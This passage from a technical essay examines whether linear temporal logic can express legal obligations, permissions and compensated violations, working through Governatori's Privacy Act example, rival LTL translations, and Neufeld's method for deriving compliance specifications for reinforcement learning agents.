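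Their own construction suggests the claim is too strong. They show that a single automaton can give all four verdicts on a formula by changing only which states count as final. By a standard result in automata theory, LTLf can describe what an automaton accepts as long as the automaton does not count in cycles, for example by distinguishing odd from even steps. Choosing different final states does not introduce such counting. So if φ is an LTLf formula, each verdict on φ can also be expressed by an LTLf formula, although it may be much longer. The same holds for the compensation pattern if ψ is also an LTLf formula, because the pattern only adds that one thing comes after another.

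A case that De Giacomo and colleagues use to show the limits of LTLf can serve as a check. A person must obtain a new permission before each entry to a restricted area. Let I stand for "the person is in the area" and P for "the person obtains permission while outside it". They hold that LTLf cannot express the rule, but the following formula does:

(¬I W P) ∧ G(I → X(¬I W P)).

Here X is the weak version of "next". The first half requires a permission before the first entry, and the second half requires a new permission between each entry and the next.

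LDLf does express more than LTLf. For example, LTLf cannot express a duty to inspect a machine every second day, whatever happens on the days between, because it cannot do the counting this requires. Regular expressions may also be a more convenient way to write metaconstraints. But a rule goes beyond LTL only if it needs this kind of counting, and a rule can respond to a violation without it.

In this framework, "violated" means only that a formula is false, and the formula φ can be about anything. If it rains on Tuesday, the forecast "no rain this week" is permanently violated in the same sense as the ban on collecting personal information.

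### What the formula leaves out

Critics of LTL can therefore accept everything about model checkers and monitors and still reply that the people who use these tools treat the formula as a standard, although nothing in the formula marks it as one.

Synthesis illustrates this well. Here engineers do not check an existing program. They give software a formula, and it tries to construct a program that satisfies the formula however the program's environment behaves. Few useful tasks are possible in every environment, so engineers also write down what they assume about it. For a program that acknowledges complaints by email, they might write:

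- G(sent → F delivered), the assumption that the mail server eventually delivers after the program sends an acknowledgement;
- G(complaint → F delivered), the requirement that after every complaint, the server eventually delivers an acknowledgement.

The two formulas have the same form, so someone who saw them without the explanations could not tell which was the assumption. If the first is false, the mail server has failed and the program need not be at fault. If the second is false although the first is true, the program is at fault.

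Engineers usually join assumptions and requirements in a conditional, "assumption → requirement". But the arrow doesn't mark what stands before it as an assumption, since the requirement also contains an arrow, and the "complaint" before that one is the event that triggers the duty. The conditional can also have unwelcome solutions. Suppose the engineers add the assumption that the mailbox never fills up, and the program can fill it with its own messages. A program that does so immediately makes that assumption false and the whole conditional true, without acknowledging any complaints. An engineer would call this cheating, but it satisfies the formula as well as any other solution does.

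The ambiguity also occurs in work on business processes. Chesani and colleagues note that researchers have begun to use LTL to describe the system itself as well as the properties it should have. In DECLARE, the process model is a set of temporal formulas, and the people carrying out the process may do anything the formulas allow. One formula for the booking service is true if a customer pays at most once. It could describe a website that removes the payment button after the first payment, or it could be a rule that customers can break. D’Aprile, Giordano and colleagues likewise use one temporal language to specify both a process and the norms for it, though they add a notion of commitment.

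Translating the formula into a richer language does not necessarily show whether it states a duty. SCIFF, a logic-programming language for checking compliance, has separate expressions for "this event happened", "this event is expected" and "this event is expected not to happen". It looks more suitable for norms than LTL because an expectation can go unfulfilled. An earlier version of *Evaluating Compliance*, by Montali, Chesani and colleagues, gives a procedure that translates any LTL formula into SCIFF so that the same runs comply. If the formula requires an event, the translation produces an expectation that it will happen. But the procedure does this for every formula, so the assumption about the mail server becomes a set of expectations just as the requirement on the program does. A reader of the translation still has to find out elsewhere which of the two is a duty.

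### Norms as content and norms as use

The strength of the rejoinder depends on what a norm is. The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin contrasted two answers in *The Expressive Conception of Norms* (1981). On the hyletic conception, a norm is a special kind of content. "Suppliers ought to acknowledge complaints" differs in meaning from "suppliers acknowledge complaints", and would do so even if nobody ever uttered either sentence. On the expressive conception, a norm results from using ordinary content to prescribe. A legislator who commands that suppliers acknowledge complaints and a journalist who reports that they do so are doing different things with the same content. Alchourrón and Bulygin write !p for the command and ⊢p for the assertion, where "!" and "⊢" show what the speaker is doing with p and are not part of p.

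On the hyletic conception, which treats norms as a special kind of content, an LTL formula is not a norm, because its content determines a set of runs and includes no "ought". So on this view G ¬A does not mean the same as the ban, but the model-checking reply does not need it to. Someone who accepts the hyletic conception can put "it ought to be the case that" in front of the whole formula and apply the model checker only to what follows. The formula then states what the norm requires.

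On the expressive conception, the rejoinder is much weaker, because the same objection applies to any sentence. "The hearing takes place within fourteen days" can be a rule in a statute or a reporter's note, and the wording alone does not show which it is. Sentences about what is forbidden also have both uses. A legislature can use "collecting personal information without a court order is forbidden" to enact a ban, and a textbook can use the same sentence to inform students that the ban exists. The deontic formula O ¬A can be used in both ways too, so a critic who rejects G ¬A because nothing in it marks it as a command would have to reject O ¬A for the same reason.

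O ¬A is still more useful than G ¬A, because it can be used to state that there is a ban, and some rules depend on such a statement. The compensation rule in the Privacy Act applies if collection is forbidden and the company collects anyway. A command cannot be part of that condition, because stating a condition does not issue a command. The condition has to state that the ban is in force, which G ¬A cannot express. A translator can add "collection is forbidden" to the basic facts of each state, or can follow De Giacomo and colleagues and use the permanent violation of G ¬A instead. The second option works for a ban without exceptions. But the Privacy Act allows collection under a court order, and a company that collects an address with such an order makes G ¬A permanently false without breaking the Act.

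## The Privacy Act example and the reply to it

The court order also matters for another part of the Privacy Act, a section on medical information that makes one ban depend on another. Governatori builds his case against LTL on this dependence. The Act has three sections:

1. It is forbidden to collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the charge of illegal collection.
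3. It is forbidden to collect medical information, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

The Act defines personal and medical information so that no information is both. As before, A stands for collecting personal information, B for having destroyed it unread, and C for a court order that authorises the collection. D stands for collecting medical information.

Suppose that on Tuesday a company without a court order records a customer's home address and blood test result at the same time. It notices its mistake about the address and destroys that record unread on Wednesday. Destroying the record excuses collecting the address, but does it also make collecting the blood test result legal?

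Governatori argues that an excuse for breaking a rule is not permission to break it. Similarly, a borrower who pays the fine on an overdue library book was still not allowed to keep it past the due date. Section 3 depends on whether the company was permitted to collect personal information, and it never was. If it had been, collecting the address would have been legal and there would have been nothing to compensate for.

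He also put the Act and the scenario to about a dozen legal professionals, including corporate lawyers, high court judges and law professors. All of them agreed without hesitation that collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori calls this only a "pseudo empirical validation", because a real one would need a decision on norms with the same structure by a court, or by a body with the authority to interpret such an act. He does not say how he chose the lawyers or what exactly he asked them. However, nobody in the dispute rejects their answer, which concerns only what the Act means and not whether LTL can express it.

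The Act sorts situations as follows:

| Court order | What the company does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Anything | Compliant |
| No | Collects neither kind of information | Compliant |
| No | Collects personal information and destroys it unread | Weakly compliant |
| No | Collects personal information and does not destroy it unread | Violation |
| No | Collects medical information | Violation |

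If a situation fits several rows, all of them apply. The company with the address and the blood test fits the third and the fifth, so it has compensated for one violation but not for another. Alechina and colleagues point out that a table like this is imprecise because it treats the facts as if they were all true or false at the same moment, whereas the destruction has to come after the collection. An LTL translation has to specify this order.

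### Four formulas for three sections

Governatori first uses G for bans and F for permissions. This gives G ¬A and G ¬D for the two bans, C → F A for the court order, and F A → F D for the rule that whoever may collect personal information may also collect medical information. These formulas contradict each other if there is a court order. G ¬A means that the company never collects personal information, while C and C → F A together imply that it does at some point. G ¬D and F D contradict each other in the same way.

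The bans in the Act are defeasible, so they give way to the exceptions. LTL has no mechanism by which one formula overrides another, and a translator has to write each exception into the ban itself. Governatori does this by negating the condition of the permission and putting it in front of the ban. G ¬A becomes ¬C → G ¬A. The condition of the second permission is F A, whose negation is G ¬A, so G ¬D becomes G ¬A → G ¬D. Finally, he replaces the plain ban on A with his compensation operator ⊗, an idea that he takes from an earlier logic of violations that he developed with Antonino Rotolo. The result is four formulas:

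| | Formula | Intended meaning | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | Without an order, collecting personal information is forbidden, but destroying it compensates | If there is no order now, the company never collects personal information from now on, or it collects some and B is true then or later |
| N2 | C → F A | With an order, collecting personal information is permitted | If there is an order now, the company collects personal information now or later |
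| N3 | G ¬A → G ¬D | If collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information | If the company never collects personal information from now on, it never collects medical information either |
| N4 | F A → F D | If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information | If the company collects personal information now or later, it also collects medical information now or later |

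The company's run has no court order at any time. A and D are true on Tuesday only, and B is true on Wednesday. Since Governatori requires the formulas to be true at every state, each of them needs checking on each day:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | True: A on Tuesday, B on Wednesday | True for the same reason | True: no more collection |
| N2 | True: no order | True: no order | True: no order |
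| N3 | True: G ¬A is false | True: G ¬A is false | True: G ¬A and G ¬D are both true |
| N4 | True: F A and F D are both true | True: F A and F D are both true | True: F A is false |

All four formulas are true throughout, so the company complies with the Act by this test. But according to the lawyers and the table of situations, it does not comply as regards the medical information.

N3 should have been false in this case, showing the violation. Its condition, G ¬A, is meant to express that the ban on collecting personal information is in force. But collecting the address makes G ¬A false, which makes N3 true. The company therefore escapes the ban on collecting medical information by breaking the ban on collecting personal information. If it had collected only the blood test, G ¬A would have been true and G ¬D false, so N3 would correctly have been false.

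N4 makes the problem worse. In the same run without the blood test, the company illegally collects an address on Tuesday, destroys it on Wednesday and does nothing else. The Act treats this standard case of a compensated violation as weakly compliant, but N4 is false because F A is true on Tuesday and F D is false. The company would pass the test if it also illegally collected medical information.

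Governatori notices the source of this result, which is that N3 and N4 together make F A and F D equivalent, since N3 is equivalent to F D → F A. He calls this side effect harmless for his purpose, and his counterexample does still satisfy the formulas. But the side effect affects what the counterexample can show, because a set of formulas that rejects the Act's own example of compensation poorly represents what LTL can do. When the formulas are tested at every state, the equivalence also requires the company's last collections of personal and medical information to happen at the same moment, as they do in the example. If the last collection of personal information came on Tuesday and the last collection of medical information on Wednesday, then on Wednesday F D would be true and F A false.

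### Compensation for more than one violation

N1 plays no part in the wrong verdict on the medical information, but its operator has a separate problem when a company breaks the ban repeatedly. Suppose a company with no court order collects an address on Monday, destroys it on Tuesday, and collects and keeps another on Wednesday. It collects no medical information. The run is A, B, A, and then nothing.

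The formula ¬A ⊗ B is true at the initial state because the company destroyed the first address after collecting it. This formula requires only one compensated violation, as does the compensation formula built from the definitions of De Giacomo and colleagues.

Testing the formula at every state gives a different result. On Tuesday, the company still has a collection to come on Wednesday, and B is not true then or later, so the formula is false. It is false on Wednesday for the same reason. It becomes true again on Thursday, when no collections remain.

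In general, ¬A ⊗ B is true at every state of a run exactly when G(A → F B) is true at the first state. If ¬A ⊗ B is true at every state, then whenever the company collects personal information, B must be true at that moment or later, since otherwise the formula would be false at that state. Conversely, if B is true at or after every collection, then from each state onward either the company collects nothing or B compensates for a collection, so the formula is true there. Governatori's procedure of checking every state therefore repairs the operator, but it also makes the operator unnecessary, because G(A → F B) already expresses the same condition.

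Neither version can match a particular destruction to a particular collection. If the company collects two addresses and then destroys one, B is true after both collections and the formula is satisfied. A translator would need a separate fact for each record. Alechina and colleagues mention two further simplifications in the treatment of B. They suggest replacing the single fact "destroyed unread" with a condition on the run, ¬read U destroyed, which is false if someone reads the record before its destruction. They also note that a real law would set a time limit on the destruction, perhaps as short as the next state.

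N1 also handles court orders incorrectly. Its condition about orders applies only to the moment of evaluation, but its condition about collections applies to any later moment. If a company has no order on Monday, gets one on Tuesday, and lawfully collects and keeps an address the same day, N1 is false on Monday. The example does not show this because its company never has an order.

### The version with compliance patterns

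Governatori and Hashmi carry the example over to the English patterns of the Compliance Request Language (CRL). Readers who compare the papers should beware of the letters. In this version, A is the collection of medical information and D the collection of personal information, the reverse of the original. Hashmi's thesis works through the CRL version with the original letters, as follows:

- R1: A isAbsent, unless R2 applies; else B.
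- R2: C.
- R3: D isAbsent, unless R4 applies.
- R4: A isPermitted.

CRL has no pattern for permissions, so it cannot express R4. Permissions matter to compliance checking because they help determine which bans are in force. Hashmi explains that one might think CRL could do without such a pattern because a compliance checker looks for violations, and nobody can violate a permission. But suppose a company checks whether it has a court order and, if so, collects personal information and then medical information. A checker that ignored the permission would apply the ban on medical information and reject this lawful process.

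A legal expert could instead work out which obligations are in force at each point and enter them by hand. In one case Hashmi reports, the expert would have had to fill in more than 25,000 states for a process of about 40 tasks, with over 100 obligations to consider. He therefore wants the software to derive the obligations in force from the rules, which requires some representation of permission.

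Since "isAbsent" translates as G ¬A, he takes F A as the translation of "isPermitted". After replacing CRL's faulty translation of "Else", he arrives at two formulas:

- LTL1: G(C ∨ (G ¬A ∨ F(A ∧ F B)));
- LTL2: G(F A ∨ G ¬D).

LTL1 requires N1 at every state, and LTL2 requires N3 at every state. N2 and N4 are no longer separate formulas, because the permissions now serve only as exceptions to the bans. This is an improvement, since a company that collects an address and destroys it, without handling medical information, satisfies both formulas, as it should.

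The wrong verdict on medical information remains. Hashmi tests a process with three tasks, in which a company collects personal information, collects medical information and destroys the personal information, all without a court order:

| After | A | D | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | False | False | False |
| Collecting personal information | True | False | False |
| Collecting medical information | True | True | False |
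| Destroying the personal information | True | True | True |
| The end | True | True | True |

LTL1 is true because, for every state, A is true at that state or a later one, and B is true at the same state as A or a later one. LTL2 is true because F A is true at every state. The process passes, although the second task breaks the law.

In this table, facts stay true once a task has made them true, so A now means that the company has collected personal information at some time. After a collection, G ¬A can never become true again, whereas in the original example it did so on Wednesday and the ban on medical information returned. A single illegal collection of personal information, once compensated, therefore lifts that ban permanently.

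The formulas also allow a company to legalise its conduct after the fact. Suppose it illegally collects a blood test result on Monday, illegally collects an address on Tuesday, and destroys the address on Wednesday. Both of Hashmi's formulas would then be true, but LTL2 would have been false if the company had done nothing after Monday. N2 and N4 cannot be the only cause of the wrong verdict, because it arises without them.

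### Three formulas that sort the runs

Alechina and colleagues accept the Act, the table of situations and the verdict on the example. They write a formula for each of the three possible results instead of translating the Act's rules one by one.

- **Fully compliant:** G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)). At every moment, either there is a court order or the company collects neither kind of information.
- **Weakly compliant:** F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D). The company collects personal information without an order at least once, destruction follows every such collection, and there is no collection of medical information without an order.
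- **Violating:** F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B))). At some moment without an order, the company either collects medical information, or collects personal information that it does not go on to destroy.

They state that the formulas partition all runs, meaning that every run satisfies exactly one of the three. One can check this by starting with the last formula. A run fails to be violating if and only if it satisfies both

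G(¬C → ¬D) and G((¬C ∧ A) → F B).

These are the second and third requirements for weak compliance, so the non-violating runs that also satisfy F(¬C ∧ A) are exactly the weakly compliant ones. On the remaining non-violating runs, the company never collects personal information without an order. Since G(¬C → ¬D) also holds on these runs, the company collects neither kind of information without an order, which is full compliance. Conversely, a fully compliant run satisfies both of the displayed formulas, the second because its condition is never true, so it is not violating. It is not weakly compliant either, because it does not satisfy F(¬C ∧ A), so the partition is correct.

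In the run with the address and the blood test, ¬C and D are both true on Tuesday, so G(¬C → ¬D) is false. The run is therefore violating, not weakly compliant, and destroying the address on Wednesday does not change this.

To check a whole process rather than a single run, a company can give a model checker the two displayed formulas. If every run satisfies them, no run contains an uncompensated violation. Hashmi's process fails this test, and the counterexample includes the state after the second task, where D is true without an order.

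The three translations are easiest to tell apart on a few example runs. In the table, A and D are true only at the moment of collection, and both Governatori's and Hashmi's formulas must hold at every state.

| Run | Status under the Act | N1 to N4 (Governatori) | LTL1 and LTL2 (Hashmi) | Class in Alechina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order; A on Tuesday, B on Wednesday | Weakly compliant | N4 false | Both true | Weakly compliant |
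| No order; A and D on Tuesday, B on Wednesday | Violation | All true | Both true | Violating |
| Permanent order; no collection | Compliant | N2 false | Both true | Fully compliant |
| Permanent order; D on Tuesday | Compliant | N2 and N3 false | LTL2 false | Fully compliant |
| Order on Tuesday only; A on Tuesday, never destroyed | Compliant | N1 and N4 false | LTL1 false | Fully compliant |

The fourth run shows that LTL2 can also make the opposite mistake about medical information, by ruling out collection that the Act permits. With a court order, the company may collect personal information, so Section 3 lets it collect medical information as well. But the company in this run never collects personal information, so F A is false, which makes LTL2 false. The formula depends on whether the company collects personal information, when it should depend on whether the company is permitted to.

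Under N2, the third company breaks the rules by not using its permission. Because N2 has to be true at every state, a company with a permanent court order would have to keep collecting personal information for ever.

Alechina and colleagues avoid these results because none of their formulas has a condition about what the company will collect later. They use C where Section 3 mentions permission, which is correct because only a court order gives permission under this Act. They had to work this out from the Act before writing the formulas, and critics of LTL regard that as the real difficulty.

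### The dispute over F as permission

Alechina and colleagues blame the translation of "permitted" as "will eventually happen". Someone with permission to park may never park, and a person who will park illegally tomorrow does not have permission to do so. They find this mistake in N2 and in N4, where the Act means that D is allowed under the same conditions as A. They make a related point about N3, which is that once A happens, the formula is true whether or not D happens.

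Governatori anticipated the objection and says he fully agrees with it, since F seems suited to achievement obligations and using an obligation as a permission should be expected to give odd results. But he thinks the translator has little choice. Deontic logic usually defines a permission as the absence of an obligation to the contrary. If a ban on A is G ¬A, the absence of the ban is ¬G ¬A, which is equivalent to F A. In his view, anyone who rejects F must either say what to use instead or admit that LTL does not support permissions. Since permissions determine which obligations are in force, a formalism without them could not represent most real legal norms.

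The derivation of F A is valid only if G ¬A correctly translates "A is forbidden". If it does not, its negation does not correctly translate "A is permitted" either. "The company never collects addresses" describes what the company does, and so does its negation. The defence therefore moves the mistake from F to G, where the contradiction in G ¬A ∧ A had already revealed it. Removing N2 and N4 did not help because N3 still contains the same mistranslation in negated form. It has no F, but its condition G ¬A is the negation of F A.

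There is also a tension in how Governatori uses "permission". The defence relies on weak permission, which is the absence of a ban, but he says the permissions in the Act are strong ones, which make exceptions to bans. He handles these exceptions by adding ¬C to the condition of N1. N2 is then no longer needed to stop the ban from applying, and it only adds a requirement that a company with an order collect something.

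The remaining dilemma is whether to use F or give up on permissions. The reply from Alechina and colleagues suggests a way to avoid both, because it expresses the effect of a permission without a symbol for it. In their scheme, a company with a court order can collect personal information or refrain, and its run is fully compliant either way. For sorting runs, that is what it means for an act to be permitted. Governatori might object that this does not treat permissions as "first class citizens", as he thinks a formalism for real norms should. His demand is reasonable for software that has to explain to a company why it may do something, but a checker that only has to separate lawful runs from unlawful ones can work without meeting it.

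Governatori uses the word "paradox" in the sense given by the logician Lennart Åqvist. In this sense, a deontic logic has a paradox if a formula is derivable in it but the formula's translation into ordinary normative language does not seem derivable, or the other way round. Such a paradox depends on the translation as well as the logic, so a better translation can remove it without changing the logic. Alechina and colleagues can therefore say that their specification contains nothing paradoxical without denying that N1 to N4 contain a paradox.

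### The same paradox in deontic logic

At the end of his paper, Governatori remarks that one can easily reproduce the paradox in standard deontic logic too. He traces it to compensation. When someone violates a ban and then compensates for the violation, the resulting state is less than ideal but still counts as legal. If a logic treats an act as permitted whenever it occurs in at least one legal state, the violation becomes permitted.

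He does not write out the deontic version, but one can reconstruct it. In standard deontic logic, an act is permitted if it occurs in at least one of the alternatives to the actual state. Suppose the alternatives include every acceptable course of action for a company without a court order. In some of them the company collects no personal information, and in others it collects some and destroys it unread. A is true in the second group, so it is permitted. By Section 3, D is then permitted too, so the ban on medical information no longer applies, as in LTL.

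One can block this result by admitting only the ideal alternatives, in which the company collects neither kind of information. The bans on A and D then both stay in force while the company is breaking the ban on A, so collecting the blood test is a violation. However, the logic can no longer represent the less-than-ideal but legal course of action that Section 2 creates. It can include an obligation to destroy the address, but nothing in it makes fulfilling that obligation count as a defence.

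Disregarding everything that happens in compensated states would not be enough either, because, as Governatori points out, such a state can also contain acts that are genuinely permitted, and a logic has to distinguish these from the compensated violation. He conjectures that a version of the paradox arises in every logic that defines permission as truth in at least one more or less legal state, but adds that someone would have to examine the existing deontic logics to find out which ones it affects.

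His remark weakens the case against LTL in particular. If the Privacy Act causes the same trouble in a logic with an operator for "ought", the lack of such an operator cannot be the cause in LTL. Anyone who replaced LTL with standard deontic logic because of this example would still need a better treatment of permission and compensation. The strict version, with only ideal alternatives, does keep one advantage over N3, since its ban on A survives a violation and can still support the ban on D. But that is an advantage over translating "A is forbidden" as G ¬A, which the three formulas of Alechina and colleagues do not do.

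## Whether a formula can stand for an obligation or a permission

The three formulas of Alechina and colleagues sort the runs correctly, but none of them expresses that collecting personal information is forbidden. Whether this is a gap depends on what it takes to represent a norm. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), distinguish explicit from implicit representation. An explicit representation is an LTL operator that behaves like "it is obligatory that". An implicit representation is a formula true of exactly the runs that comply with the norm, which they call a compliance specification.

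They write O(p | q) for "when q is true, p is obligatory", and treat every obligation as a maintenance obligation. A state violates O(p | q) if q is true in it and p is not. A run complies if it contains no such state, so the compliance specification is G(q → p). For the ban on collecting personal information (A) without a court order (C), q is ¬C and p is ¬A, which gives G(¬C → ¬A).

One could also read this formula explicitly, as "when there is no court order, not collecting is obligatory". The difference between the readings matters most when someone negates the formula:

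| | Explicit reading | Compliance specification |
|---|---|---|
| G(¬C → ¬A) is true | The ban is in force | The company never collects without an order |
| G(¬C → ¬A) is false | The ban is not in force | The company collects without an order at least once |

Under the explicit reading, the company would have permission to collect only if it collected illegally, which is the same fault as in reading G ¬A as a ban. The compliance specification avoids this fault because nobody uses it to state that the ban exists.

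In the doctoral thesis *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which extends the joint paper, Neufeld (2023) traces the dispute over the Privacy Act to this difference. Alechina and colleagues think that describing the behaviour that violates nothing is enough to represent a norm, whereas Governatori wants to express norms as rules.

### The proof and its disputed step

Neufeld and colleagues offer a general proof that no LTL operator behaves as an obligation. They credit the conjecture to Governatori, writing both alone and with Hashmi.

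Suppose there were an LTL operator OB such that OB(p, q) means "p is obligatory when q", and such that a run satisfies OB(p, q) if and only if it complies with O(p | q). The proof derives a contradiction from this. It also assumes that at least one run complies with at least one obligation, which is hard to deny. With the privacy ban as the obligation, it goes as follows:

1. Take a run on which the company never collects anything. This run complies with the ban.
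2. Truth and compliance coincide, so the run satisfies OB(¬A, ¬C).
3. OB(¬A, ¬C) means that not collecting is obligatory without an order. Its negation therefore means that not collecting is not obligatory without an order, or in other words that the company may collect.
4. That is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so the run complies with it.
5. Truth and compliance coincide, so the run satisfies ¬OB(¬A, ¬C).
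6. The run satisfies both a formula and its negation, which is impossible.

Step 5 relies on an assumption the proof has not made. The original condition makes an obligation true of exactly the runs that comply with it, but step 5 applies the condition to the negation of an obligation. A defender of OB can reject this extension. Under the original condition, ¬OB(¬A, ¬C) is true of the runs that violate the ban, and the run in step 1 does not violate it.

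Neufeld and colleagues themselves give a reason to deny that a formula can stand for an obligation or a permission. They remark that compliance differs from truth, because a run can comply with an obligation and also with the opposite permission, although the two cannot both be in force. The thesis also distinguishes a norm, which people can comply with, from a statement that reports a norm, which is true or false. For example, "There is no duty to refrain" reports the absence of a norm, and it is odd to ask whether a company has complied with an absence.

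If the defender rejects step 5, the proof no longer rules out an operator that meets the original condition. G(q → p) meets it for every obligation of the form O(p | q). But the defender cannot then read the negation of any such operator as a permission, because the negation is true of the runs that violate the obligation.

A shorter argument reaches the same result without step 5. Suppose the company collects an address without an order on some run. The ban is still in force on that run, so a formula that means "collecting is forbidden" must be true of it. But the run breaks the ban, so a formula that is true of exactly the runs that comply must be false of it. Therefore, if the ban can be broken, no formula can both mean "collecting is forbidden" and be true of exactly the runs that comply.

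Neither argument relies on time or any temporal operator, so both apply equally to O ¬A in standard deontic logic. That formula avoids the contradiction because it can be true without being complied with, as it is on Tuesday, when the company is breaking the ban. The theorem is therefore not specific to LTL. It shows that stating a norm and testing for compliance are different tasks for a formula in any language.

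LTL formulas about a company's events cannot state a norm, even if they are not required to test compliance. Suppose two companies in different countries go through exactly the same events, and only one of the countries has a Privacy Act. Every LTL formula about those events has the same truth value for both companies, but "collecting is forbidden" is true for only one of them. No combination of temporal operators can therefore turn A into the statement that A is forbidden. To express the prohibition, the states would have to contain facts about the law as well as the company. Standard deontic logic represents this information through its ideal alternatives, which can differ between the two countries even when the events do not.

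### Permissions exclude no run

Under the implicit approach, a permission's compliance specification must be true of every run, because every run complies with a permission. Any formula that is always true will do, such as A ∨ ¬A. This has the strange result that the same formula serves for permission to collect addresses, to park or to vote.

A weak permission has no effect on any formula, and a strong permission affects only the formula for another norm. For example, the exception for court orders turns G ¬A into G(¬C → ¬A), which is true of more runs. Conflicts between duties work in much the same way. If a duty to keep records during a lawsuit outranks a duty to destroy them after a year, a translator adds "and there is no lawsuit" to the condition of the duty to destroy.

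Permission concerns options, but a logic can express which options a company has without expressing which of them the law permits. LTL evaluates one run at a time, so no LTL formula expresses that a company can collect information in the next state and can also refrain. In a survey for the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe a richer logic, CTL*, which adds the operator E, "there is a continuation on which". The CTL* formula EX A ∧ EX ¬A expresses that the company has both options. But the formula is also true of a company without a court order, even though the law permits only one of them.

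### The objection that someone must do the reasoning first

Governatori considers the implicit approach in the conclusion of his paper. He grants that one could generate all the runs of a transition system that do not breach the norms and then derive formulas from those runs. But he calls this kind of "ex post analysis" useless and gives two reasons.

One claim is that the system would always pass the check, making the result uninformative, because the formulas came from the system itself. This is true only if someone removes the violating runs before the check. The formulas of Alechina and colleagues come from the Act and the classification of situations under it, and they mention no particular company. A model checker can test any process against them, and some processes fail, as Hashmi's does.

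Governatori's other, more serious reason is that before anyone can write the formulas, people have to work out which norms hold at which times and which runs violate them. That is easy for the Privacy Act but soon becomes unmanageable by hand for larger bodies of law. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, warns that manual translation into LTL is prone to human error. In traffic law, for example, a driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. A translator has to know that turning right counts as proceeding, and what counts as safe.

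### A prover that finds the bad states

Neufeld and colleagues automate part of this work. They work on reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each state. Other researchers had already built tools that keep an agent's behaviour consistent with an LTL formula. A shield, for example, blocks any action that is too likely to make the formula false. To use these tools for norms, an engineer needs a compliance specification.

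The method starts from norms written in defeasible deontic logic, which has rules for obligations, exceptions and priorities, as well as rules of the form "X counts as Y", called constitutive norms. The theorem prover SPINdle takes a list of facts and a set of these rules and reports which conclusions follow. The number of steps it needs grows only in proportion to the size of the rules.

The algorithm goes through every possible set of labels, a label being a basic fact that can be true in a state. For each set, it does the following:

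1. It gives the prover the labels in the set as facts, together with the norms. In the version in the thesis, it also adds the negation of every label that is not in the set.
2. It collects everything that the prover can show to be obligatory.
3. If the prover cannot show that one of these obligations is fulfilled, it marks the set as bad.

The compliance specification then says that the run never enters a state with a bad set of labels.

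In the thesis's example, someone should save electricity if a room is empty, and having the lights off counts as saving electricity. The labels are "on" and "empty", so there are four possible sets of labels. When the room is not empty, no obligation arises. When it is empty and the lights are off, the prover derives both the obligation and its fulfilment. Only the set with both labels is bad, so the resulting formula is G ¬(on ∧ empty). No person had to work out that leaving the lights on in an empty room breaks the rule.

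### The Privacy Act as input

The Privacy Act has the labels A, B, C and D, which form 16 sets. Leaving aside Section 2, on compensation, for now, the rules can follow the wording of the Act closely, including the rule that makes permission to collect medical information depend on permission to collect personal information. Neufeld handles a rule of the same form by temporarily adding a symbol for permission to the logic.

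| Labels in the state | What follows from the rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any set with C (8 sets) | Neither ban applies | Allowed |
| No labels; B alone | Both bans apply, and the company keeps them | Allowed |
| A alone; A and B | The company breaks the ban on personal information | Bad |
| D alone; B and D | The company breaks the ban on medical information | Bad |
| A and D; A, B and D | The company breaks both bans | Bad |

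Six of the 16 sets are bad. To exclude them correctly, the formula has to describe each set in full, including the labels that are absent. The published formula leaves this out and joins only the labels that are present. For the set containing A alone, it gives G ¬A, which also excludes a state where the company collects an address under a court order. Applied to all six sets, the published formula amounts to G ¬A ∧ G ¬D, and the exception for court orders has disappeared. The mistake is easy to repair. The set containing A alone should give G ¬(A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬D), and likewise for the others. Together, the six corrected formulas are equivalent to

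G(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D)).

This is a slightly shorter form of the condition that Alechina and colleagues wrote by hand for full compliance. The prover derives it from the separate rules, without anyone first noticing that C determines both bans.

Suppose a company illegally collects an address on Tuesday and destroys it unread on Wednesday. Tuesday's set contains only A, so it is bad, and the formula rejects this run just as it rejects the run of a company that keeps the address. Section 2 of the Act treats the two companies differently. The algorithm cannot, because it classifies each state separately, and Tuesday's state contains no information about what the company will do on Wednesday. A formula of the form "never enter a bad state" cannot express G((¬C ∧ A) → F B), however the bad states are chosen. LTL can express that condition, so the limitation comes from the algorithm rather than from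 LTL.

The method therefore answers part of Governatori's objection. People still have to write the rules, but they no longer have to work out how the rules combine in every situation.

The drawback is computing time, because each extra label doubles the number of sets. Twenty labels give about a million sets, and 40 give about a trillion. Labels that no norm mentions can be left out, and the algorithm has to run only once, before the agent starts learning. Even so, a large statute could easily take too long to process.

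### Norms about actions

Many norms concern what people do, while the labels describe only the state they are in. For example, a driver at a red light must stop. If stopping is an action and not a label, the prover can derive the duty to stop but never that the driver has fulfilled it, so every state with a red light counts as bad. Conversely, driving is a harmless state, but a driver who drinks while driving breaks a rule.

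A second algorithm deals with this by describing each action through the states before and after it. It adds one action at a time to the facts and runs the prover again. If the action turns a bad state into a compliant one, the formula requires the action in that state. If the action causes a violation in an otherwise compliant state, the formula excludes it. With "driving, then not driving" as the description of stopping, the duty at a red light becomes

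G(red light → (driving ∧ X ¬driving)).

Such descriptions can be badly wrong. In another example from the thesis, a driver must sound the horn when an oncoming car swerves into the lane. An engineer might describe sounding the horn as "the other car is swerving, and in the next state it is not". This formula is false if our driver sounds the horn and the other driver ignores it, and true if our driver does nothing and the other driver corrects course unprompted. Neufeld concludes that a reliable description must fit every occurrence of the action and no other action. Whether one exists depends on which labels the agent has.

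Another defect in the published pseudocode is that, when several actions would each fulfil a duty, it makes the first one it tries mandatory and excludes the rest. For example, a person who could lawfully either repair a machine or switch it off would have to do whichever the pseudocode tried first.

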